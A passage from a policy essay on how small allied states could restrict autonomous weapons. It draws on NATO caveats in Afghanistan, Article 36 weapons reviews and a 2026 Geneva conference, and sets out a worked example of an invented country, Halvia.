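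The restricted countries also lost goodwill. Other soldiers called their contingents "ration consumers". Rick Hillier, a Canadian general who commanded the whole force in 2004, frequently gave tasks to other countries' troops because his own country's contingent was so restricted. After Canada loosened its restrictions in 2005 and fought in the dangerous south, it seemed to have more influence in Afghanistan than Germany, which had more soldiers there.

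However, Saideman and Auerswald report no case in which NATO excluded a country for its caveats. Germany and Italy, whose troops were tightly restricted, made some of the largest additions when European governments sent more troops in late 2009 and early 2010. *NATO at War* explains that NATO depended on volunteers and had to offer them ways out, or reluctant members would have voted against most missions. The United States, the strongest ally, also limited its own forces. In 1999 the Clinton administration sent attack helicopters to Albania for the Kosovo war but never authorised them to fight. These cases are good evidence that an alliance short of soldiers will tolerate caveats, but a commander with enough partners could be choosier.

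A caveat on AI would have to work much faster. Canadian officers in Afghanistan sometimes waited 24 hours or more for an answer from Ottawa, but officers cannot consult their capital when a target is available on a network for only a few seconds. The state would have to set the limit in advance, for instance by giving its officers user accounts that cannot release an autonomous weapon against people.

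Software could also help a government enforce restrictions on its own troops. Colonel Roger Housen, who led Belgium's contingent in 2003 and 2004, needed guards for trips to the Panjshir Valley to collect heavy weapons. His minister refused to relax a caveat that kept Belgian troops in Kabul, but Housen took Belgian guards anyway, largely because his superiors would not find out unless somebody died. With a network that recorded every action, his government would have found out, provided that it could read the record.

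### Exemptions, contributions and joint action

A state that bans autonomous weapons will almost certainly exempt the guns that already protect its ships, as New Zealand's ministers did in substance in 2021. An exemption for "existing" systems would soon cause trouble, because the state will replace the gun or its software. It is safer to define the exemption by what the system may fire at, where, and who can stop it. Even then, the exempt category can grow. For example, an interceptor bought to protect a harbour might, after an update, chase drones back to the people who launched them.

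Earlier disputes showed that New Zealand's contributions to American-led coalitions and Spain's remaining bases had very different effects. In Afghanistan, allies valued troops more when they could use them freely, so soldiers with many caveats would compensate poorly for a restriction on AI. A radar in an exposed place would be more useful to the ally, but it would also feed the targeting network that the restriction concerns, so a government should decide what the ally may do with the data before offering the radar. Extra human operators might be the easiest contribution to defend at home, since a state that insists on human approval will need them anyway.

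Joint action makes each participant harder to single out, but a group can still lose the terms it wanted, as happened at the Geneva conference of November 2026. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening opponents had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that early on Saturday the majority was offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and that by 3:30 that morning "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, but the final mandate supports this account.

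A handful of allies could avoid that by passing the same rule in their own parliaments, where neither Russia nor the United States has a veto. The United States would then have to adapt its procedures only once, and the partners could compare how they applied the rule. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that governments agree on some points about autonomous weapons, though the argument over whether to have a treaty tends to hide this. But Washington feared in 1985 that restrictions would spread from one ally to others, as they would here, so the partners would do better to share a limit on their own forces than a ban on American drones at their airfields.

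### Weapons reviews as a common standard

Many allies already have a procedure that could support these bargains. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but a 2019 count found fewer than 20 known to carry out the reviews (Buchan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). Belgium, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Norway do so.

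A legal reviewer can approve a system with conditions. For an AI system that nobody can fully explain or predict, Buchan suggests conditions such as limiting it to defensive use, limiting it to stable surroundings, or requiring direct human control at all times. A government could therefore restrict its own forces through a routine legal decision, which would attract less attention abroad than a new law. It would also attract less attention at home, because states usually keep their reviews secret.

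Buchan argues that reviews should cover targeting software as well as weapons, because software that processes information used to choose targets is a "means of warfare." By that reasoning, a state that buys Maven for its army should review it first. The United States, which never joined the protocol, reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy but not other means of warfare, so a small state might have to review software that its ally had never reviewed in this way.

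Updates make the task harder. In Buchan's view, only a material change requires a new review. Making a drone lighter would not require one, but giving defensive cyber software the ability to pursue an enemy on the enemy's own networks would. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. If a system changes every few weeks, someone has to decide which changes are material, and the supplier will usually know about them first.

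Allies have begun to share how they conduct legal reviews of weapons. France has proposed exchanging procedures, and in 2022 the United States joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing a list of good practices. Australia has convened three expert meetings on the subject. At the third, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts described how their countries conduct these reviews, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

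A shared verdict is much less likely. Each state tests a weapon against the rules that bind it, so Norway would have to reject a cluster shell that an American reviewer could approve. A state that bans autonomous attacks in national law would also have to tell its reviewers to apply the ban, because the ban is not international law. Some governments proposed a special international body while drafting the protocol, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), but Article 36 leaves the decision to each state.

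Allies could more usefully share the evidence behind a weapons review. A buyer would want to know which targets and conditions the tests covered, how an operator stops the weapon, and which updates would change either of these. Each state could then apply its own law without asking its ally to accept that law. Suppliers and armed forces would still withhold some test results.

Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the provision, welcomed better reviews but argued that they were not enough to deal with autonomous weapons. The group has a point, because a review helps a state apply a limit that somebody has already set.

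### A model restriction

Suppose that Halvia, an invented coastal ally of five million people, passes a law with three rules.

1. The armed forces will not use a weapon that selects and attacks people, or a vehicle, vessel, aircraft or building with people in it, unless a member of the forces approves each attack.
2. Members of the forces may serve in exercises, operations and headquarters with allies that do not follow rule 1. They may not order, request or approve an attack that rule 1 would forbid to Halvian forces.
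3. Rule 1 does not apply to a system that defends a ship against approaching missiles, aircraft or boats while a sailor supervises it and can stop it.

Rule 1 doesn't forbid a ship's gun to fire at missiles or drones, so rule 3's exemption matters only when the approaching aircraft or boat has a crew, and a mistake would kill people. Halvia could limit rule 3 to missiles and drones, but its sailors would then have only seconds to approve each shot at a crewed jet.

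An ally invites 120 Halvian soldiers to a two-week exercise in which its drones choose and attack dummy vehicles. Rule 2 lets the Halvians take part, and they fly their own drones with a person approving each attack. The exercise still includes the ally's autonomous weapons, so American officials reviewing its budget would have no reason to say it uses too little AI.

When the organisers of a joint exercise mix the crews, a Halvian sergeant may take a turn at the ally's control station and release its drones to pick their own targets among dummies that stand for soldiers. She has attacked nobody, so she has not broken the law, but she is practising something she could not legally do in a war. To keep its restriction in place, Halvia should tell its soldiers to train under the rules they would fight under, and give the organisers a written caveat saying so before they plan the exercise. The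 ally then has to put one of its own operators at the station, which is a small burden if it knows in advance.

Halvian radars and drones feed a shared allied targeting network that suggests 200 targets in a day, 80 of them vehicles with people inside. Halvian analysts check the labels on 30 of these vehicles and confirm that all 30 are military trucks. The network then assigns the 30 trucks to allied drones that attack without further approval.

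No Halvian has ordered, requested or approved an attack, so everyone has obeyed the law. But Halvian analysts helped decide what 30 autonomous attacks would hit, and the people who campaigned for the law would be right to feel misled. Halvia cannot just tell its analysts to avoid targets meant for autonomous weapons, because the software matches weapons to targets after the analysts have finished.

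Halvia would do better to ask the network to tag every target its staff confirm, so that the software offers only weapons that wait for a person's approval before attacking. NATO's Maven has a similar feature that lets countries mark an image as unsuitable for targeting. If the ally wanted to use an autonomous drone anyway, its own analyst could confirm the truck again from other data with a little extra time and work, so the tag would keep Halvians out of the attack without preventing it. The tag would also be lost if the ally copied the data into a network that did not recognise it. The restriction as written fails in this case, and adding the tag turns it into a mild assistance restriction.

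The ally asks to base 40 autonomous armed drones at a Halvian airfield. They would patrol a strait and could sink landing craft without waiting for approval. The three rules don't forbid this, because they cover only Halvian forces. Rule 2 would also allow Halvian soldiers to guard the airfield and fuel the drones.

This suits the ally, but Halvia's voters would find that their law against autonomous attacks on people allows such attacks from their own runway, which an enemy might bomb. If the government refuses the request, it adopts a territorial restriction, the kind most likely to provoke Washington. If it agrees, it should ask for conditions during the negotiation, while the ally still wants its consent. It could ask that a person approve every attack launched from Halvia in peacetime, that the ally give notice of any update that changes how the drones are controlled, and that both countries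 investigate accidents together.

In the weeks before a war, the peacetime condition would have the same weakness as Denmark's nuclear rule. Halvia could reserve for itself the right to lift the condition, as Norway did with its limits. Halvia would have to rely mostly on the ally's word that it was complying until something went wrong, when the drones' records would show whether a person had approved the attack. Without the extra agreement, the model restriction does not address the request.

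### The campaigners' objection

Campaigners would say that such terms leave the rule with little effect. Human Rights Watch made the same complaint about the cluster munitions clause. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged governments to make sure that the draft text in Geneva was "only strengthened, not cut down or weakened". The objection is stronger for AI. Members of the cluster munitions convention destroyed their own stockpiles, which was a large gain even if some kept helping the United States. A country of five million has few autonomous weapons to give up, and it could easily contribute to more attacks through an allied network than its own forces would carry out.

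The usual objection to a stricter rule is that fewer countries would accept it. Halvia plans its defence with its allies, and a law that forbade all help would force its officers out of the headquarters where they do that planning. A parliament worried about an attack might never pass such a law, or might repeal it at the first sign of danger, much as five countries near Russia abandoned the landmine treaty. The milder law would still have some effect, since it governs what Halvia buys for decades and gives its officers a legal ground for refusing an order.

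That reply justifies letting officers serve in joint headquarters, but not leaving the tag out of the targeting network, because the tag would be such a small burden on the ally. Halvia could also publish each year how often its officers had refused a task under rule 2 and whether the ally had honoured the tags. Danish voters never got that kind of information about visiting warships, and without it Halvia's voters could not tell whether their law had any effect.
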